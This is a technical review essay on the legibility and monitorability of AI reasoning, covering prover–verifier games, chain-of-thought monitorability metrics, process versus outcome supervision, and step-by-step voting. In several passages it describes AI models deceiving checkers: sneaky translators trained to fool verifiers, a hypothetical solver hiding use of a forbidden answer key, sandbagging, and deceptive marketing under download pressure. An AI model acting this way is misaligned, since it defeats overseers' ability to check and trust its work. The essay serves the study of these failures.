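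Let correct(x, z) be 1 if solution z to problem x ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score. For an honest translation z and a sneaky one z′, the verifier's training minimises

CE(correct(x, z), v(x, z)) + λv(x, z)² + CE(correct(x, z′), v(x, z′)) + λv(x, z′)².

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for scores that are far from the truth, and the terms with λ = 0.005 discourage large scores. The translator writes four texts for each problem and role. Let v′ be a text's score after rescaling the four scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is then

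- −2 if the text breaks its role, by changing the solver's answer or by giving the right answer when it should be sneaky;
- −2 if it keeps to its role but v′ is zero or less;
- v′ if it keeps to its role, v′ is positive, and the role is sneaky or the solver was right;
- −v′ if it keeps to the honest role and v′ is positive, but the solver was wrong.

The last rule seems meant to stop the translator from making wrong answers persuasive, but it only partly does so. With four texts, v′ cannot exceed about 1.7, so −v′ is always higher than −2, and an above-average score earns more than a below-average one even when the solver is wrong. The protection has to come from the verifier because, as Kim and Lee acknowledge, both roles in the idealised version of the game try to trick it whenever the solver is wrong.

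They used Llama-2-7b-chat, an older 7-billion-parameter model, as both the solver and the translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier. They trained on 16,000 grade-school problems and tested on 1,024 others.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The legibility tax almost disappears, as expected, since the translator copies the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The gap of nearly 35 points between the two games probably exaggerates the benefit of separation, because the prover in the ordinary game had no room to reason before it wrote its proof. Kim and Lee say this could have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

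There is less evidence that the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They observed that the texts became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to fool the verifier. The verifier was also much closer in size to the translator than Kirchner's verifier was to the prover, so the experiment provides less evidence about weak checkers overseeing strong systems.

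### What a rewritten solution can leave out

In one of Kim and Lee's sample problems, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver correctly adds 42 and 126 to get 168. Before training, the translator showed this addition. After eight rounds, it worked out 42 and 126 and then gave 168 without showing the addition. The trained sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and gave 126. Because the working is the same in both, a reader has to do the addition to know which answer is right.

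The shorter text is easy to read but lacks what Emmons and colleagues call coverage, because it no longer contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. Legibility and coverage can differ widely. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and its final reasoning scored 4.0 out of 4 for legibility but 0.8 for coverage.

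A complete derivation may still differ from the one the solver used. Kim and Lee call their honest translator "faithful", but they mean only that its final answer matches the solver's. They prompt the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward does not depend on whether it does. If a solver found the answer key in a file it was not supposed to open, the translator could still write a correct derivation of that answer, and the verifier would be right to accept it.

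The rewritten text contains no trace of the theft. As with Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, this matters mainly to a reader who wants to predict what the system will do next. A monitor can't fill in a missing motive the way it can fill in a missing arithmetic fact. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. The model's text isn't fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the fact can still follow it.

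Separating the translator from the solver also helps with control. Kirchner and colleagues warn that directly optimizing the chain of thought could teach a model to hide its intentions. With a translator, developers can optimize the translation instead and leave the solver's own reasoning alone. They still need to keep that reasoning and have a person or model read it, since the translation is no substitute.

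### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's study of December 2025 concerns the original chain of thought. Its 13 evaluations are of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** the monitor has to say whether a change, such as an added hint, influenced the model's behaviour.
- **Process:** experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- **Outcome property:** the monitor predicts something that researchers can measure independently, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests.

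The score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses its simplest form, which multiplies sensitivity (the share of real cases that the monitor catches) by specificity (the share of innocent cases that it clears). A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

Intervention tests need a correction, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Let p₀ and p₁ be the rates of that answer without and with the hint, and let s be the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. Then

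R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

corrected sensitivity = min(1, s/R)

g-mean² = corrected sensitivity × √(specificity with the hint × specificity without it).

For example, suppose a hint raises the rate from 20% to 80%, so R = 0.75, and the monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers. The corrected sensitivity is 0.8. If both specificities are 0.9, the score is 0.72.

This correction can overstate the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor catches. Out of 100 responses with the hint, 80 give the hinted answer, perhaps 60 of them because of the hint, and the monitor flags 48 of these 80. If all 48 are among the 60 that the hint caused, the monitor catches 80% of them. But 20 of the flags could fall on the other hinted answers, in which case it catches only 28 of the 60, or 47%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the corrected figure is an upper bound and derives the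 matching lower bound. A monitor with a higher score therefore doesn't necessarily catch more of the answers that the hint changed.

### The monitorability tax

To study how model size affects monitorability, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared their monitorability at equal capability.

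The monitorability tax comes from this comparison. It is the extra computation needed to use a smaller, easier-to-monitor model that reasons for longer. For example, if the smaller model used a tenth of the computation per token but wrote 15 times as many tokens, each answer would take 50% more computation. If the larger model used that extra computation to reason for longer, it would become slightly more capable than the smaller one. OpenAI also calls this small loss of capability a "monitorability tax", since it is the same tradeoff measured at equal computation instead of equal capability.

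OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which could matter a lot if the smaller model has to write many more tokens.

Developers can use less computation by asking follow-up questions only about the responses they want to inspect. OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint, then gave the monitor both the answers and the new chains of thought. In preliminary tests, this generally improved monitorability, especially for models that had initially reasoned briefly. The new reasoning helped more than the answers alone, which suggests that it revealed information the models left out of their answers.

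### Whether training reduced monitorability

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose early and then changed little overall. The sandbagging test, which checks whether a monitor notices a model deliberately underperforming, seemed to be an exception because its score fell late in one run.

Guan and colleagues later found that this fall was a measurement error. The test samples each problem 30 times with the prompt that encourages underperformance and 30 times without it. The original analysis kept every problem on which the target behaviour was more common with the prompt. Even if the prompt has no effect, about half of all problems pass this filter by chance. As training went on, the model mostly stopped sandbagging, so more and more of the problems that passed the filter contained no sandbagging for the monitor to detect.

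The new analysis uses 60% of the samples to decide whether the prompt had a clear effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. From about step 600, fewer than a tenth of the problems qualify, which is too few to report, so the test doesn't show whether monitorability on sandbagging fell or held up. Monitorability was also very low on Scruples, a test of whether models reveal that they are going along with a user's opinion, so a stable average can hide low scores on individual tests. The stability also didn't last, given GPT-6 Astra's later decline.

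Developers can also train for monitorability directly. Fu and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on three models and had three monitors judge the results. The average score rose in all 27 combinations, or in 26 when they used the lower bound. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 30.5 points. In one example, a model under pressure to win downloads has to market an app that secretly collects data. Without the monitorability training, the model reasoned that it must refuse to deceive, then advertised the app's privacy anyway. The trained versions still advertised privacy, but they explained in their reasoning that they did so because of the pressure for downloads.

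One of the three methods creates a worrying incentive. A model receives 4 points when it gives in to the pressure and says so, loses 2 when its reasoning and answer disagree, and gets nothing when it resists. In tests of deception, it therefore scores higher by deceiving openly than by being honest. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive when a model tries to evade the monitor, and their main comparison leaves out accuracy on ordinary tasks, so the full drawbacks are unknown.

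### Accuracy, computation or faithfulness

Developers give up different things for legibility, depending on the method. Kirchner's game lowers accuracy by about 20 points. Kim and Lee's translator keeps the accuracy but uses some computation to write a second text for people to check. That text may be unfaithful, meaning that it may not be the reasoning that produced the answer. The main drawback of running a smaller model for longer, or of asking follow-up questions, is the extra computation.

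The best tradeoff depends on what people need to know. If the answer is self-contained, like a proof, a translation that passes a sound check is enough, and little is lost if it doesn't faithfully reflect the original reasoning. For an agent with access to a company's systems, the reasons for an action matter as much as the result, so it is better to use more computation and keep the original reasoning.

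The 20-point accuracy loss is a poor guide to the loss elsewhere because it comes from one dataset of fairly standard problems with known answers. Current models solve nearly all such problems, which leaves little room for a loss that large. On harder problems, the loss could be larger or smaller. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Training for correctness alone made solutions unintelligible in Kirchner's experiment, but OpenAI's two later runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability. These results come from different tests, though, since the first concerns judging whether a solution is right and the second concerns inferring why a model acted.

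Grade-school problems are also unusually easy to check. A judge who can't follow a solution can often work out the answer in 45 seconds and compare. Nobody can do that with a long legal analysis or a new result in mathematics, so a confusing solution would probably do more harm in those fields, where developers also have the fewest known answers for training a verifier.

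## Learning from feedback on individual steps

If people can read a system's steps, they can give it feedback on where a solution went wrong, as well as on whether the answer is right. The system should then learn from fewer examples, so legibility would raise capability for a given amount of data. Experiments and theory support this under some conditions, but feedback on steps is often expensive to produce or unreliable.

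### What each kind of feedback tells the learner

Suppose that someone buys four pens at £3 each and two notebooks at £5 each, and a model has to work out the change from £30. It writes:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12.
2. The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10.
3. Together they cost 12 + 10 = 21.
4. The change is 30 − 21 = 9.

The change should be £8. Outcome supervision gives the whole solution a score of 0. Process supervision marks steps 1 and 2 as right and step 3 as wrong. Step 4 subtracts correctly from a wrong total, so a grader can stop at the first mistake. The first mistake could be in any of the four steps, or there could be none, so process feedback distinguishes five cases and outcome feedback only two.

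Outcome feedback can still locate the mistake if the model tries the problem many times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the others:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 12 of 16 attempts are right, the other four make the mistake above, and all 16 begin with the same two steps. Each right attempt scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, and training applies that score to the attempt's whole text. Steps 1 and 2 therefore get 12 small pushes up and four large pushes down, which cancel out. The correct version of step 3 gets only pushes up, and the wrong version gets only pushes down.

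Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) object in *Save the Good Prefix* that outcome rewards give no credit for the correct steps in a partly successful solution. If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, all score zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if most of the steps were good. Process feedback should therefore help most on problems that the model almost never solves.

Outcome feedback also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In one example, a model must work out how many face masks someone uses in two days. It correctly finds that the person uses six a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two. The answer, 12, is right, so the solution gets full marks.

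### Early experiments in mathematics

That example comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, in which Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on about 7,000 grade-school problems. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate solutions written by people. In the outcome-based version, it wrote its own solutions and learned from those with the right answer.

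Each trained model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem. The researchers either took the most common answer or chose one with the help of a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions. They also asked people to look for faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
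| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on steps barely improved the answers, but it made the reasoning behind them much sounder. It also needed hundreds of tokens of human-written solution per problem, while a final answer takes one to four. For someone who only wants right answers, outcome supervision was more efficient. The figures for faulty steps are rough because graders disagreed. The 12.4% could be as low as 2.1% if both graders had to find a fault, or as high as 22.8% if one was enough.

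Sounder steps did help when the system could decline to answer. When it skipped the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for the model trained on human-written steps, but only threefold for the one trained on final answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can judge its confidence better when the steps are reliable.

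They also found that a reward model trained only on final answers had partly learned to check steps. Its judgements agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect this is because recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers. By contrast, a system scored on how satisfied people are could do well by manipulating them.

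*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. The OpenAI team had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions and used the labels to train a reward model based on GPT-4. For each test problem, a reward model picked the solution it rated highest out of 1,860. The model trained on steps picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on outcomes, although the outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. On recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and mathematics, the three methods scored 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3% respectively.

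The two reward models had also learned from different kinds of solution, so the researchers ran a cleaner test. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with different feedback, using their large reward model in place of human graders. Process supervision did better at every size of training set, from one to 200 solutions per problem. Labelling mainly convincing wrong solutions, instead of a random selection, made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

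This is good evidence that a system can learn from fewer examples when it gets feedback on individual steps. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the improvement in the large-scale experiment was equivalent to using about eight times as much pretraining computation. That estimate doesn't include the labour of producing 800,000 labels.

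OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described the result as a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics. An alignment tax is the performance developers lose by making a system safer, so a negative one means the safer method also performs better. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics.

The experiment doesn't fully support that description. Lightman and colleagues trained only the models that judged solutions, not the model that wrote them. They showed that step labels produce a better judge, but they did not test whether rewarding steps that people approve of produces a better problem-solver. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* also objected that the experiments measured capability and supported claims about safety only by analogy.

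### Why developers turned to outcome rewards

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no feedback on individual steps, yet the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
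- A model in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the process.

The last problem grows with the scale of training. R1-Zero's training involved more than five million attempts, so a judge that wrongly approved one in a thousand would have given over 5,000 mistaken rewards. Lightman's reward model only had to choose among finished solutions, and the model that wrote them was never trained on its scores. This may be why DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers.

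DeepSeek also rejected learned reward models that judge only the outcome of a reasoning task, for the same reason. It used fixed rules instead, such as comparing a number with the known answer or running code against tests. Its experience is therefore evidence against using learned reward models in large-scale training, and only indirectly against feedback on steps. Feedback on steps might have worked with a reliable rule for checking them, but no one had such a rule for most reasoning.

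The company had another reason to avoid supervising the reasoning, which was its hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might keep a model from finding better ones. The later model, R1, began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, so comparing it with R1-Zero gives a rough test:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
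| Graduate-level science | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |

The results are mixed, and R1 also had several further stages of training, so they neither confirm the hypothesis nor rule it out.

### Step feedback without human labels

Outcome rewards are now common wherever a program can check the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes them as easy to collect but sparse, and process rewards as more informative but harder to collect and easier to exploit. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that step feedback can lead to needlessly long reasoning unless something else limits its length.

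Much of the research in 2026 tries to derive feedback on steps from outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a checker to mark each step of a solution and then judge whether the final answer is right. The checker's reward depends only on the final judgement. If marking the steps accurately helps it judge the answer, training should improve the marking too. A 4-billion-parameter checker trained on only 3,200 solutions with known outcomes scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning. It beat every other trained process reward model in the comparison and prompted versions of GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, but not OpenAI's older o1-mini.

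This turns Uesato's observation about outcome-trained reward models into a training method, and it avoids the expense of step labels. It depends on the steps being informative, because a checker can't judge an answer from steps that have nothing to do with it. *STRIDE* (2026) similarly trains a checker that turns the outcome into a written comment on each step.

These checkers are still learned models, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their quirks without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks whether each step takes and returns the kinds of input and output specified for that type of step. This requires no labels and removes the learned judge that a model could exploit. But the program checks only what is specified. In the shopping example, a rule that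 step 3 must return a number would accept 21.

Estimating a step's value from outcomes can also take many attempts. A common method restarts the model many times from the same point, much as Du and colleagues did. That is easy with text, but *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that nobody can reset a real robot to an arbitrary moment.

### Learning from worked solutions

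Besides having its own steps graded, a model can learn by imitating good solutions from another source. DeepSeek compared imitation with outcome rewards on two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model. One copy went through more than 10,000 training steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. The other imitated 800,000 samples produced with R1 and had no reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained copy scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for the reinforcement-trained copy, and also did better in programming, by 57.2% to 40.2%.

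Written reasoning was thus a very effective way to pass on an ability that another model already had. The comparison doesn't show how a model first gains that ability, since R1 acquired much of its own through outcome rewards. It also didn't test whether the text had to be readable to people, and the maze experiments showed that models can sometimes benefit even from irrelevant traces.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, work out how many examples worked solutions can save. They imagine a rule that produces one token from the text so far, and that a system applies T times to reach an answer. One learner sees only questions and final answers, while the other also sees every token in between. Let d be the VC dimension of the set of possible rules, ε the error rate the learner must reach, and δ the acceptable chance of failing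 to reach it. Up to constant factors, the number of examples that suffices is

answers only: (1/ε) × [T × d × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)]

with steps: (1/ε) × [d × log T × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)]

With 1,000 steps, the main term is roughly a hundred times smaller for the learner that sees the steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) improves the second bound, proving that the number of examples need not grow with the length of the chain if d is finite.

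Feedback on individual steps doesn't always reduce the number of examples needed. Joshi and colleagues prove that some sets of rules require a number of answer-only examples proportional to T, but if there are only N possible rules, both learners have the same guarantee, (2/ε) × [log N + log(1/δ)], which doesn't depend on T. Long chains can then be just as learnable from answers as from steps, at least in terms of the amount of data.

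Seeing the steps can still greatly reduce the computation needed for learning. It turns a chain of 1,000 tokens into 1,000 small problems, each of which is to predict the next token from the known text before it. Without the steps, the learner has to find a rule that produces the right answer through intermediate tokens it has never seen. For one simple family of rules, Joshi and colleagues show that a learner can succeed in a reasonable amount of time with the steps, but not from answers alone. The second result relies on an assumption that follows from the security of standard encryption. They consider this reduction in computation perhaps the biggest advantage of training on a chain of thought.

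Their results assume that the examples contain no errors, that one of the candidate rules is exactly right, and that the same rule applies at every step. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) allows the steps to be random. Its general bound requires the error in predicting a single step to be at most the allowed total error divided by the number of steps. In a chain of 1,000 steps, the error at each step would have to be 1,000 times smaller than the error allowed for the whole chain. This is an upper limit on what the learner needs, and the proof uses only one random step from each example, so the real requirement may be much lower.

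### How much the steps reveal

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, explain why some worked solutions teach more than others. Normally, the number of examples a learner needs grows as d/ε, where d again measures how many rules are possible. A wrong rule that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time reveals itself in only about one example in 100. If its working differs from the correct working more often than that, a learner that sees the working can reject it sooner. The number of examples then grows as

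d / I(ε)

I(ε) is the smallest value of −log p among all rules whose answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time, where p is the probability that both a rule's working and its answer match the correct ones on a random question. This smallest value belongs to the wrong rule that is hardest to detect.

For example, suppose ε is 1% and the hardest wrong rule differs from the correct one, in its working or its answer, on 30% of questions. Then I(ε) = −log 0.7, or about 0.36, and the learner needs about 36 times fewer examples. If the working differs only when the answer does, I(ε) is about 0.01 and the steps don't reduce the number of examples needed. In the shopping problem, a solution that went straight from the prices to the change would reveal a habit of adding wrongly only when the answer came out wrong.

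In simulations with two simple families of rules, the number of examples needed closely followed these predictions. But I(ε) doesn't depend on whether a person can read the steps, so translating them into a private code would leave it unchanged as long as different steps stayed distinct. The theory supports showing a learner informative steps. Readable steps have an advantage when people must write or grade them, or when the learner already knows human language, as large models do.

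### When outcome feedback is nearly as good

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They show that the data needed to learn from outcomes is at most the data needed to learn from steps, multiplied by a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps.

Their method resembles working out the prices in a shop from a pile of receipts that list the items but show only the total. One receipt doesn't reveal any single price, but enough different receipts do. Similarly, a learner can look for step rewards that add up to the observed total for each attempt, then train on those estimated rewards. For any way of acting, the error in its estimated value is at most about

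H^(3/2) × √[C × log(R/δ) / n]

where H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, R the number of possible reward rules, and δ the chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover the steps that matter, and it is large if the recorded attempts rarely include them.

The two lines of theory compare different learners. Jia's outcome learner sees every step of each attempt and lacks only grades for the individual steps, while Joshi's answer-only learner doesn't see the steps at all. Seeing the steps is therefore valuable, but grading each one may add little if the learner already sees them. Jia's result also requires good coverage and a set of reward rules that includes the true one.

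This result is less favourable to outcome feedback than it sounds. The learner needs eight times as many attempts to keep the same guarantee when the number of steps doubles. Good coverage is also hard to get in language. If the model's situation at each step is the whole text so far, covering the last step means covering the entire solution, and few attempts will produce the same one. Process feedback has the same coverage problem, so the comparison between the two still holds, but neither guarantee is then very useful. The result also concerns only the number of examples needed, not the computation needed to find the right rewards.

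Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between the two kinds of feedback in practice probably comes from the training methods, which fits the recent work on deriving step feedback from outcomes. They also prove that a step's advantage, meaning how much better it does than the model's average choice at that point, can serve as an ideal step reward. This suggests that advantage is a good quantity to derive from outcomes.

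### Learning by reading past attempts

An outcome reward reduces an attempt to one number, even when the text of the attempt shows what went wrong. *GEPA* (2025) presents a method that uses this text to improve a language model's instructions without changing its weights. The model works on a task and records its reasoning, the tools it called and what they returned. It then reads these records, diagnoses problems in ordinary language and proposes changes to its instructions. After testing the changes, it combines lessons from instructions that did well in different ways.

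The paper compares GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which used 24,000 attempts. GEPA improved much faster per attempt and finished with a substantially higher score, often making large gains from just a few attempts. It also beat MIPROv2, the leading earlier method for improving instructions, by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on the 2025 AIME.

This is stronger evidence for the value of readability than the results on worked solutions, because GEPA depends on a model understanding the record. If the record were in a private code, the model could not use it to diagnose problems. The improved instructions are also in plain language, so a developer can read what the system has learned, which is much harder with changes to the weights.

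But the record contains more than reasoning. A tool's error message may show exactly what failed, so GEPA might learn quickly even if the reasoning around it were unclear. An experiment could test this by scrambling the reasoning and leaving the tool outputs unchanged. New instructions also have limits, since they mostly draw on abilities the model already has. Reinforcement learning changes the network, so it may catch up with GEPA on tasks that need a new skill.

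### Robots that learn from written reasoning

If written steps help mainly during training, developers could remove them afterwards. Robots are a good way to test this, because writing steps before each movement slows their reactions.

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) trains models that take in images and instructions and produce robot movements. The researchers used other AI models to add written reasoning to existing recordings of robots, describing the plan, the current part of the task, the next motion and what is in view. The robot's model learned to write this reasoning before choosing an action. Doing so before every action can slow the robot significantly.

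*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) sets out ways to train on the reasoning without writing it at run time:

- The model learns to produce reasoning before it learns to act, or alongside it, as a separate exercise.
- The model learns to reason before acting, but the researchers leave the reasoning out of some training examples, so that it can also act without it.
- The model sees the reasoning during training but doesn't have to learn to produce it.

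These methods assume that the network learns from written reasoning to represent useful things, such as where an object is, and that it keeps this knowledge when it no longer writes the reasoning out. To check whether extra computation alone explains the benefit, the researchers also train a model to produce about as many meaningless "thinking" tokens as the written reasoning would take.

Whether the gain survives without the written reasoning should depend on the task. Choosing the next small movement may take few dependent steps, so a network that has learned what to look for could do it in one pass. In competition mathematics, by contrast, models lost most of their accuracy when He and colleagues removed the chain of thought. If a robot can do without the text, legible training data would raise its capability, but its operators would have no reasoning to read. They could ask a model trained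 with the second method to write its reasoning when they want to inspect it, but the robot would then move more slowly and might act differently from when it doesn't write.

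## Splitting tasks into separately checked parts

Splitting a task into readable steps makes it possible to check each step before the next one depends on it. These checks can also make the finished system more reliable. Around 2018, the non-profit research group Ought began studying whether people could solve a hard problem by breaking it into questions small enough for someone who knew little about the rest of the problem to answer. Ought called this factored cognition. It later argued for building AI systems from steps that people understand and supervise, an early version of the case for process supervision.

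### How errors build up and how voting removes them

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99.9% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of getting all s steps right is 0.999^s, which is about 37% for 1,000 steps and practically zero for a million.

If the steps are separate, the system can attempt each one several times and keep the majority answer. Let e be the chance that one attempt is wrong. With three independent attempts, at least two are wrong with probability

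3e²(1 − e) + e³

For e = 0.001, this is about 3 in a million. Five attempts reduce it to about 1 in 100 million, because three of the five must now be wrong.

| Attempts per step | Chance of a wrong step | 1,000 steps all right | 1,000,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 3 in 1 million | 99.7% | 5% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99% |

To achieve this, the system has to vote at each step, before a mistake spreads. If it voted only on finished attempts, practically no attempt at a million-step task would be right from start to finish, so voting could not select a correct answer.

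These figures assume the attempts fail independently, and a few exceptions are enough to invalidate them. Suppose the million steps include ten on which the model gives the same wrong answer in 80% of attempts. The average error rate rises only from 0.1% to about 0.1008%, and a test on a sample of steps would probably miss the problem. On each of these ten steps, one attempt is right 20% of the time, a majority of three about 10% and a majority of five about 6%, so extra votes make errors more likely. With three votes per step, the chance of getting all ten right is less than one in a billion.

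### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Reasoning models of the time, working alone, could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with slightly more.

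The researchers used a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, for each move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to write the next move and the resulting position, which a program passed to the next call.

For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If a single attempt is right with probability p, and all the wrong attempts agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

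1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

At 99.9% accuracy, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. Requiring a lead of three usually takes fewer attempts than always taking five votes, since nearly every step ends after three attempts that agree.

The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. To finish s steps with probability t, the system needs a lead of

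k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

At 99.9% accuracy per step, a task a thousand times longer requires the winning answer at each step to lead by only one more vote. The total cost therefore grows as s × ln s, where s is the number of steps, which is only a little faster than the number of steps itself.

Meyerson and colleagues also worked out the cost of larger parts. If each call handles m steps, the cost is roughly proportional to

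s × k / [p^(m−1) × (2p − 1)]

With p at 99.9%, parts of ten steps cost under 1% more than single steps, parts of 1,000 steps cost 2.7 times as much, and parts of 10,000 steps cost about 22,000 times as much. By this formula, a fairly accurate model can work in parts of several steps at little extra cost. But the formula holds p constant, and Meyerson and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as a model's context fills with earlier work, which would favour smaller parts.

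With k set to 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, although errors in individual votes were not fully independent. In an early test, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps if errors were independent. This happened on many more steps when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers. One step needed 18 rounds of voting.

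The system dealt with this by discarding two kinds of suspicious answers and asking again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, and formatting mistakes often accompanied confused reasoning. Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate, but it removed some of the repeated mistakes, which voting can't remove.

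The result is little evidence about how to find a decomposition, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied one. They defined a step as one move and put the strategy in every prompt, so the model only had to apply a known rule to a known position. They acknowledge that a short program could do the same. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a plan reliably, separately from whether it can think of one. Models often suggested the same strategy when nobody gave them one, so supplying it may have helped only modestly here. It would help much more on a task where finding the plan is the main difficulty.

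Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which models propose ways to split a problem and other models vote on the proposals. They call its results on multiplying large numbers promising but preliminary. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be split into easy steps.

Voting requires only a small part of legibility. The fixed format made answers comparable, so a program could look for exact matches between moves without anyone following the reasoning behind them. Votes measure agreement, so a mistake that most attempts share will pass.

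### When splitting makes agents worse

In most tasks, agents start without a complete plan and have to share much more information than the position of twenty disks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents on six kinds of task, from software engineering to web browsing. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave each arrangement the same tools, prompts and amount of computation.

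They tried four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work alone and the system combines their results. In centralised teams, a coordinator assigns work and checks the results. Agents in decentralised teams talk to one another directly, and hybrid teams have both a coordinator and direct contact between agents.

| Task | Change from a single agent | Type of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | Centralised |
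| Web browsing | +9.2% | Decentralised |
| Planning in a game | −39% to −70% | All four |

These are relative changes. For a system that solves 30% of problems, an 80.8% gain would raise that to 54%, and a 70% loss would lower it to 9%.

The financial questions divide well. For example, one agent can look into a company's costs while another looks into its sales. In the planning game, each choice limits the later ones, so an agent needs to know what the others have done and why. A single agent can see its whole history, but a team has to compress that history into messages, which leave things out and take computation the agents could have used on the task. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that agents' pictures of their situation overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

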